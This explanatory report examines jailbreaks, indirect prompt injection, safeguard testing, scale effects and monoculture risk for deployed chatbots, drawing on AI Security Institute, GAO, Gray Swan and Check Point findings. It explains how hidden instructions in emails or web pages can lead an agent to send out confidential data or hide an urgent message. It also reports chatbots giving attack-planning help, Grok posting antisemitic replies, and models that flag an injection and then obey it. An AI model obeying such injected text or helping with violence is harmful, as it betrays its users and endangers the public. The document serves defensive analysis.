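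Even a low error rate affects many people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set their detector to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. At that setting, it caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If the pharmacy gets 10,000 ordinary questions a day, a 5% rate means 500 are wrongly flagged. A company can lower that number by raising the detector's threshold, but more jailbreaks will get through.

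Stricter refusals can make a model look safer, as they did for the K2 Team's earlier model, so a fair test has to include harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that covers both harmful and harmless requests. It combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common attack methods.

Classifiers also need computing power. The computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so a classifier one-tenth the size of the chatbot would add about 10% if it read everything. Screening all messages with a tiny classifier and sending only the suspicious ones to a large one may take less computation. If the tiny classifier adds 1%, and the large one uses as much computation per token as the chatbot but reads only 5% of the text, together they add about 6%. Output classifiers can also delay the reply, because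 the software has to check the text before showing it.

### Harder to break, but still breakable

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

In some cases, newer models took much more work to jailbreak. The institute compared two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older model and more than seven hours to break the newer one. The attacks then got answers to 98% of the requests on the older model and 89% on the newer one.

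The figure of 40 comes from a single pair of models. On the older model, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the newer one required inventing a new attack. Much of the difference may therefore reflect whether the developer had defended against known attacks. Defending against known attacks is still useful, because most people who want to misuse a model probably can't invent a new one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

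Safeguards improved more slowly outside biology. For one model, an expert needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of request. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes. Its users can remove the trained refusals with few resources and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Using data from a public contest with human attackers, the AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Conley and Chang cite a study that found resistance to fixed lists of attacks improved along with general ability, but found little connection between the two when the attackers could adapt, as the people in the contest could.

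The AI Security Institute has continued to break newer systems. In February 2026, it announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, reports that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. One non-biological jailbreak in the earlier tests took only 10 minutes. The longer time may mean that developers have extended their stronger defences beyond biology, but the comparison is weak because the models and requests were different.

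This trend may become harder to follow. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the institute would not get access to test the two companies' new models. Three days later, the institute published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour as an agent, so it could evidently still test at least one of those models. Testers who have to wait for a model's release can still find jailbreaks, but by then attackers can look for them too.

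FAR.AI measures security in money instead of hours. The simplest measure divides the total amount that testers spent by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, but this can make a model look easier to break than it is. Suppose testers spend $9,000 finding one jailbreak and another $1,000 finding 99 minor variations of it. The average cost is $100, but an attacker who needs only one would have to spend about $9,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore also estimates the cost of finding the first jailbreak.

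In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions on requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the task, so strong safeguards at two companies offer the public limited protection if other companies sell similarly capable models with weaker safeguards.

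Better safeguards can still give governments and companies time to prepare. The AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when it becomes cheap and widely available to malicious users. During this period, the developer of a model that can find software flaws could, for example, let defenders use it to repair their systems while its safeguards delay attackers. The buffer eventually ends because other developers can build equally capable models for less and less money.

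### GAO's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested finished products instead of bare models. In spring 2026, its staff covertly tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two helped with a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two with an attack on the electrical grid.

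The chatbots refused requests or removed information, and some of the companies' systems suspended accounts. GAO's staff got around these safeguards with common techniques and obtained each plan in less than 12 hours. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible.

This test is closer to real misuse than Cisco's because it included the safeguards around the models and checked whether the answers would work. It doesn't provide a success rate, since GAO describes one attack plan per chatbot. The results can't be used to rank the four chatbots either, because the chatbots produced different kinds of plan and GAO doesn't say which produced which.

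### Whether the answer gives real help

GAO acknowledges that the information in the plans wasn't new. Some people argue that a jailbreak matters only if the answer gives users real help they couldn't find elsewhere. If a customer tricks a pharmacy's chatbot into reciting the dosage printed on a medicine packet, the chatbot has broken a rule but has hardly increased anyone's ability to do harm.

There is a good case for this view, because most success rates count compliance, and a model can comply with an answer that is wrong, vague or useless to a beginner. The AI Security Institute says of its own comparison of the two models that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. For similar reasons, StrongReject rates how specific an answer is, but even a specific answer can be wrong.

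However, information can be available elsewhere and still be hard to use. GAO says that the chatbots put together in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months. That speed might help someone who would otherwise give up after a week of searching. To measure how much the chatbots help, researchers would have to give one group a chatbot and another only ordinary sources, then compare what each could do. GAO's test had experts check the finished plans, which shows that the plans were feasible but not how much the chatbots had added.

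Chatbots can also offer help that isn't on any web page, such as suggesting why a particular laboratory experiment failed. The AI Security Institute found that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at this kind of troubleshooting. It also found that the forbidden information it obtained with its universal jailbreaks was almost as accurate as what a similar model with no safeguards would give.

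The argument also applies only to information. An insult hurts the person who receives it even if the internet is full of similar insults, and a leaked phone number can cause trouble even if it also appears on an obscure web page. If a jailbroken agent deletes a company's files, it makes no difference that the user could have learned elsewhere how to delete them.

How much real help a jailbreak gives is therefore a better guide to how serious it is than to whether it matters at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a similar rating system, which would grade a jailbreak by how much capability the user gains, how many kinds of request it works on and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The dosage jailbreak would presumably rank near the bottom. A universal jailbreak that gave beginners expert help with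 a pathogen would rank near the top, even if it took seven hours to find, because the finder could share it with others, who could then use it within minutes.

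## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what the model reads

The pharmacy's manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. A message from a stranger contains an instruction written for the assistant, and the assistant follows it. This differs from a jailbreak because the manager asked for nothing forbidden.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party makes the model act against its user by putting text where the model will read it. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* calls this a "hidden trap".

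Some of the safeguards against jailbreaks therefore do little against prompt injection. Safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, but forwarding an email is an ordinary task that is harmful only because the manager didn't want it. Suspending the manager's account would punish the victim, and the attacker may not have an account.

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. SecurityWeek equates this with jailbreaking, and OWASP's list puts both under prompt injection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) instead describes prompt injection as an attack by a third party. Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, since a customer whose message overrides the pharmacy's system prompt may also get past the model's safety rules.

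### Commands and data in one stream

Databases once had a similar problem. If a website pasted a customer's name straight into a database command, the database could run whatever the customer had typed in the name field. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

A language model has no such separation, because the system prompt, the manager's request and the emails all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers add markers to show where each part begins and who supplied it, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee it, so a well-chosen sentence in an email can override them.

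Developers can't just train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in an email, because the user may want it to follow some of them. For example, a manager might ask the assistant to follow the returns procedure that a supplier has sent. The model has to infer what the manager wants to tell whether a sentence in the email is a command or just information.

### How an email summary can leak data

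Suppose the manager's assistant can read the inbox and send messages. The harness fetches twelve emails and adds them to the context. One contains a supplier's confidential prices. Another looks like an advertisement but includes a request for any assistant reading it to send those prices to an outside address.

Most of the time, the model writes the summary, perhaps mentioning the odd request. But it also gives some probability to a continuation containing a command for the harness to email the prices. If sampling picks that continuation, the harness sends them, because the manager has allowed the assistant to send mail. The model then writes a normal summary, and the manager notices nothing.

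The software developer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, calls the conditions for this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Without the supplier's email there would be nothing to steal, without the stranger's email there would be no malicious instruction, and without a way to send data out the prices would stay in the conversation. Besides sending email, a chatbot can send data out by opening a web page or loading an image. Each of these sends a request to someone's server, and the request can carry data.

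This is context leakage, so deduplication and differential privacy would not have helped.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan ran it with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

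The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, but left four from a trial round out of the success rates. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a harmless task and about to read a text such as an email, a code file or a web page. The participant wrote part of that text. To succeed, the attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide this from the user in its reply. Software checked the action and a language model judged the reply, although nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

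In one scenario, instructions hidden in a marketing email cause an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user could then miss the deadline. Blocking every way to send data out would not stop this attack, because no data leaves the company.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as email or shopping software (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training data.

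Across all the models, scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that the models share a weakness, probably in how they learn to follow instructions.

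Companies have since replaced these models, and at least one successor was more resistant. The rerun attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What a low success rate means

Attackers can retry injections, as they can jailbreaks, so even a 0.5% success rate leaves a model with limited protection. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within about 138 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and about eight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. During the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

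However, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. They made about 12,000 attempts on it, or roughly 320 per scenario if spread evenly, so someone attacking one of the other 24 might fail far more than 138 times. Those 24 may still be vulnerable, since 320 straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.9%.

The 0.5% success rate also counts failed drafts. An attacker can test drafts on their own account and send victims only one that has worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The competition's rate is therefore closer to the chance that a new draft works than to the chance that a tested attack does. At 0.5%, an attacker would need 200 drafts on average to find one that works, and could then send it to thousands of inboxes.

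Real attacks would probably succeed less often than those reruns, which used the original conversations. The participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker usually can't see the victim's inbox. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the filters they normally run around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn, not an estimate of how often real products fail.

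### Injections on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl's web pages. It looked for typical phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was a real attempt, and had people check the results. Many of the attempts were pranks, such as an instruction to tweet like a bird. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, some wanted to keep AI systems away, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business.

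A small number were malicious and tried to steal data or destroy files. Google found 32% more of these in the February 2026 snapshot than in the November 2025 one. Most were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had already published. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint reported real cases in the same week.

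Google did not say how many malicious cases it found, so the 32% increase is hard to interpret. It could mean a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Two snapshots three months apart are also weak evidence of a trend.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026, revised in November), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387.

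Only 13 of these were meant to extract data, and nine of the 13 targeted only the system prompt. Another 157 were meant to make the model run harmful commands. These two groups are the closest match to Google's malicious category and together make up at most 1.1% of the total. If Google's category was about as small, a 32% rise would mean a few dozen more cases.

Most injections on the web thus don't look like attacks on users. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of them on their own sites, while comments and other posts by visitors accounted for only 2%. Thousands were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. The largest group was meant to make the model produce nonsense. Khodayari and colleagues class these as offensive, although some may be meant to deter AI systems, as in Google's examples.

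About 87% of the injections were invisible to human readers, hidden for instance in the page's code or in text the same colour as the background. They also tended to last, as 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials.

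| What the model received | Followed the injected instruction | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most likely to comply, at 8% on plain text. Plain text is probably riskier because removing the HTML also removes the signs that the instruction was hidden, so it looks like part of the article. Errors, mostly from pages too long for the model, explain little of the difference, since excluding the failed trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%.

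In six trials, the model flagged the injection and then followed the injected instructions, so a warning in the answer does not prove that the attack failed.

Both searches probably missed the most dangerous attacks. They checked public pages for known phrases, so they could not detect injections in email, private documents or pages that show the injection only to AI visitors. Someone who wanted the pharmacy's supplier prices would be more likely to email the pharmacy than to wait for its assistant to visit a website. The two studies are good evidence that crude injections are rare on the open web, but weak evidence about how common targeted ones are.

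### Defences and what they can guarantee

| Defence | What it can guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Nothing, though it lowers the success rate | The model may ignore instructions the user wanted it to follow |
| Detectors | Nothing, though they block many known attacks | False alarms and extra computing |
| Limits on permissions | No harm through a removed tool, if the software enforces the limit everywhere | Users lose the tool |
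| Keeping untrusted text away from actions | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan | The assistant can't do tasks whose steps depend on that text |
| User confirmation | No listed action goes ahead without approval | Interruptions, and careless approvals |

Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over emails and web pages. They show it examples in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. The large differences between model families in the competition suggest that training helps, but all 13 models still failed sometimes. One of them, Meta's SecAlign-70B, is named after a published method of training models against prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues found that the open-weight models, including this one, were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

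A detector can scan text for injections before the model reads it, but injections are so rare on the web that false alarms are a serious problem. At eight affected pages per million, a detector that caught every injection and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every eight correct ones. Many of the false alarms would probably come from articles about prompt injection, which made up most of the matches in Google's early searches. A false alarm may not matter much if it only makes the model skip a web page, but it could if the flagged text is a customer's email.

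Attackers can adapt to defences against prompt injection, as they can to jailbreak detectors. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which new attacks got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Google describes its protection of Gemini in Workspace, its office software, as a continuous effort in which human testers look for new attacks so that engineers can block them.

Limits on permissions work differently because ordinary software enforces them. If the pharmacy's assistant has no tool for sending email, no sentence in a message can make it send one. Willison argues that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, since an assistant that can't read private data or outside text is much less useful.

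Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, applies this idea. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off agent mode and deep research, restricts images in answers, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. It also limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so a search may return old results or none. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

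The setting doesn't stop the model from reading or obeying an injection, so a malicious sentence in an uploaded file could still make a summary wrong. In workplaces, administrators also decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to be especially careful with actions that change something an outsider might see, because an attacker could read the stolen data there. For example, an assistant that can't send email could still leak data by commenting on a document shared with a supplier.

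The assistant can keep more of its tools if its designers separate planning from reading. A planning model sees only the manager's request and writes the steps, such as "open the invoice, find the amount and show it to the manager". A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. An instruction in the invoice can make the second model return the wrong amount, but it can't add a step that sends the customer list to a stranger.

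Such a design gives only partial protection. If the plan is to pay the account named in the invoice, whoever wrote the invoice chooses the account. So the software also needs rules about what information each action may use, such as paying only accounts the pharmacy has used before. And if the manager asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

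User confirmation is simpler. Before sending a message or making a payment, the software asks the manager to approve it. The software should show the actual recipient and contents, because a compromised model may describe the action misleadingly. Leaving the model to decide when to ask is less reliable. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, a policy of asking first only partly reduced one model's accidental disclosures.

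The software can't ask the user to confirm every action, though. Few people would want to approve each email that an assistant marks as read, yet marking an email as read was the harmful action in the contract-deadline scenario. People who see dozens of requests a day may also start approving them without reading them. Confirmation is most useful for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

### The flaw in Lockdown Mode

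In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The weakness was in a feature that previews a web page when the page's code appears in the conversation. The preview runs in a sandbox that should keep it from contacting outside servers without the user's consent, but Check Point found a gap that Lockdown Mode did not cover.

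An attacker could have used the gap to steal messages from a conversation, for example through a malicious prompt or a shared chat. In the desktop app, this could have happened without the user clicking anything. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* adds that an attacker could also have shown the user a convincing fake window, perhaps to collect a password. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, about seven weeks before the report. Check Point's demonstration is not evidence that anyone carried out the attack.

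This would have been context leakage. A model more resistant to injections might have made some versions of the attack harder, but the route for getting data out was in the software around the model. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described another such route in March, in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could have leaked a user's messages and uploaded files through it.

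Willison had inferred from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. The inference seems sound, because Lockdown Mode would otherwise have little purpose. Check Point's finding shows that Lockdown Mode had a gap too. OpenAI does not claim that the mode makes theft impossible, and warns on its help page of risks from enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques.

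The flaw is only a limited argument against restricting permissions. Engineers can close a gap in a sandbox for all users at once, whereas more training usually only makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions. But engineers can close only the gaps they know about, and each new feature that connects ChatGPT to the outside world may add another. A pharmacy therefore has good reason both to turn on Lockdown Mode and to keep patients' records out of conversations that don't need them.

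## How scale and public release multiply each risk

When OpenAI fixed the flaw in Lockdown Mode, the fix reached all users at once. A faulty update can reach them just as quickly, and even rare failures have many chances to occur when a model is widely used.

"Scale" can mean a model's parameter count, the amount of text in its training data, how often people use it, or how many products companies have built on it. Model size and data size can change how likely each reply is to go wrong. More use raises the total number of failures without changing that likelihood, and products built on the same model share its faults.

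| | Toxicity | Bias amplification | Training-data leakage | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Disputed: little change from GPT-1 to GPT-3 | Disputed: dialect prejudice grew in one study, but other biases vary by model | Up in pretraining, disputed in fine-tuning | Disputed for the success rate, up for the harm a success can do |
| More training data | Disputed: the mix matters more than the amount | Disputed, for the same reason | Down for the average passage, up for the number of people in the data | Probably up, but hardly tested |
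| More uses | Up in total | Up in people affected | Up in total | Up, as more people look for them |
| More products on one model | Up: one bad update can reach them all | Up: the same people lose out everywhere | Up: each product can reveal the same number | Up: one bypass may work in many products |

Leakage has a downward entry because a model's memory is limited, so doubling its training text leaves less room to memorise the average passage. But the extra text also contains more people's phone numbers, and developers who collect more data usually train a larger model on it, which tends to increase leakage again. The entry for jailbreaks is "probably up" because safety training may not cover the extra languages and formats, a problem called mismatched generalisation.

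### Rare failures at three billion messages a day

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI put the figure for all plans at more than 3 billion, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer count. The expected number of failures is simply

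failures per day = failure rate × replies per day

If one reply in a million is a failure, 3 billion messages produce about 3,000 failures a day, or 1.1 million a year.

The volume of messages is almost certainly higher now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time of that count, and CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that OpenAI passed a billion in July 2026. If messages had grown only in line with users, there would now be about 4.3 billion messages and 4,300 failures a day. This estimate is rough, partly because the newer total includes people who use only OpenAI's coding tool. It may also be too low, because people tend to send more messages the longer they have had an account. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

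Counts of chat messages also leave out much of what agents do. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79% of the tokens by then, up from 19%. If the pharmacy has an agent process 100 orders in an afternoon and each order takes 50 calls to the model, the model has 5,000 chances to go wrong. However, the 46-fold rise in tokens overstates the growth in such chances, because agents reread the same text as they work.

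The effect of bias has to be calculated differently, because it can't be seen in a single reply. If a hiring model lowers a group's chance of an interview by one percentage point and screens a million applicants from that group, about 10,000 of them lose an interview, and nobody can identify which ones.

### Why tests before release miss rare failures

Suppose a developer tests a model on n prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be while still giving a clean result 5% of the time:

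(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", a test of 3,000 prompts with no failures is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 3 million failures a day at 3 billion messages a day. This is an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero. But if the true rate were one in a million, a test of this size would reveal a failure only about 0.3% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million replies with no failures.

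Generating that many replies is cheap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users* gives a price of $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's less expensive models, after a cut in summer 2026. At that price, three million replies of 500 tokens each would cost about $1,800. Judging them is much harder, since even a judge with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise about 3,000 false alarms for perhaps three real failures. The prompts would also have to resemble what the public will ask, which the developer doesn't fully know before release.

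To get more out of a small test, Jones and colleagues measure each query's probability of failing, however tiny, instead of recording whether it failed. They fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In this trend, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about −2.7 at 10,000 queries and −1.8 at 100,000, where the riskiest query would fail about 1.7% of the time. This projection would give a developer some warning even if the small test had produced no failures.

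In tests of dangerous requests, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This is useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and 3 billion queries is more than 30,000 times as many as 90,000. The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. In these tests, a language model wrote the queries without adapting them to the answers, whereas a determined attacker would adapt.

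### When many employers use the same model

TechRepublic reports that two million businesses use OpenAI's platform. Researchers call the dependence of many users on one system "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which lets one disease destroy the whole harvest.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about 0.03% of qualified applicants (0.2⁵) are rejected by all five. If they all use one model that gives the same verdict every time, 20% are rejected by all five. An audit of any single employer would not detect this difference, because its rate of wrongful rejection is 20% in both cases.

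A 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues, *Picking on the Same Person*, calls this outcome homogenisation and measures it as

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if failures were independent

A value of 1 means that the failures are unrelated. In the example, it is 0.2/0.00032, or 625. Real employers would score much lower, because they write different adverts and instructions and sampling adds some chance to each decision. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. Results were mixed for systems that shared an underlying model, and depended on how developers had adapted it. It is therefore reasonable to worry that employers using one model will reject the same people, but how often they do has to be measured in each case.

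*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, shows mathematically that employers can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, every employer rejects her, whereas if employers judged separately, one might recognise her ability after another had missed it. Each employer may still gain by adopting the algorithm and so have no reason to avoid it.

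Using a different supplier may not help either. In 2023, Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech, and found that some people's inputs were misclassified by every available system. Improvements to one system mostly helped people whose inputs another system already classified correctly. Similarly, all 19 models in Törnberg's dialect study rated writers of African American English as less hireable. An applicant who writes in that dialect could face much the same penalty even from employers who had carefully chosen different models.

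Security failures can be correlated too. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025, with 652 billion tokens, about 12% of the total. With its reasoning turned off, it did worst against Cisco's multi-turn attacks. OpenRouter's figures don't separate the two reasoning settings, so the number of exposed products is unknown, but being easy to jailbreak evidently doesn't stop developers from using a model.

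### One bypass for everyone

Public release lets anyone look for jailbreaks, whereas testing before release involves a limited number of people and a limited time. If each person who tries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, fifty testers would almost certainly find none, while 100,000 members of the public would find about ten. Once one of them posts a jailbreak online, others can use it.

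A test before release measures how often people succeed when they have to find their own way past the safeguards. Once a working jailbreak is public, the better measure is how often it works for people who copy it, who may have no skill at all. Low prices help attackers who search for their own jailbreaks. At Luna's price, the replies to 10,000 attempts would cost about $6, so the risk of losing an account is probably a bigger obstacle than the bill.

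Publishing a jailbreak also helps defenders, because the developer can read the same forums and block it. An attacker who wants a jailbreak to keep working has a reason to keep it secret. A public jailbreak may therefore spread widely but work only briefly, at least when the developer still controls the model.

### Open weights can't be recalled

A company that runs its own model can change the weights, add a classifier or suspend an account. Once it publishes the weights, people can download them and run the model without any further contact with the company. The company can still release a safer version, but it can't alter or delete the old copies, and it usually doesn't know who has them.

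Releasing a model's weights affects the four risks differently. Someone can fine-tune a downloaded model to be abusive or to stop refusing requests, with no one monitoring its use. If the model has memorised a man's phone number, anyone with the weights can search for it indefinitely, and a deletion request can change only future versions. Bias is the one risk that open weights may make easier to manage, because an employer can audit the exact version it uses and know that it will stay the same.

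The pharmacy could also run an open model on its own computers, without sending customers' questions to another company or risking a supplier's faulty update. Researchers depend on open models to look inside the network, and the best evidence on memorisation comes from models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also published the training data. Open weights let smaller companies build products without one supplier's permission, though thousands of products built on one open model would still be a monoculture.

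Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open weights should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models and ordinary sources. They found that existing research was not enough to measure it. The comparison seems fair, particularly since people keep jailbreaking closed models too. But a company that withholds weights can still publish them later, and it can't take them back once they are out. This is a strong reason for caution if the model could help a novice with a pathogen, though it hardly matters if the model's worst output is an insult.

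### Grok's 16 hours

Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, so thousands of people can read a single bad reply. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes Grok's developer, xAI, which explained that an update to the software around the model had brought back old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. These instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

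Grok therefore answered hateful posts with more hate, much as language models do when given toxic prompts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company's engineers found which lines of the instructions were responsible by changing them and observing the effect, and later published the new system prompt.

This may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had told Grok a few days earlier not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that experts thought Grok's training data had probably contributed. The accounts are compatible, because an instruction to match hateful posts does more damage in a model that has learned to write them. xAI's experiments are more direct evidence, but outsiders can see only the company's summary.

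A short automatic test after every software change might have prevented the incident, because the failure was common enough for users to notice within hours. Testing the model before release would not have, since the fault came from instructions added afterwards. xAI had already had a warning in May 2025, when an unauthorised change to the system prompt made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. The company promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, but the July instructions came in through a code update, so a check on direct edits to the prompt might have missed them.

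### The CCDH and CNN test

A much larger share of replies can fail when the requests are dangerous. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The test used one account in the US and one in Ireland and produced 720 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

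The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Perplexity helped in 100% of responses, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than not, and Claude discouraged the user 76% of the time. The researchers needed no clever technique to get this help. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* explains that they put clues to the user's motives in the prompts, which should have made refusing easier.

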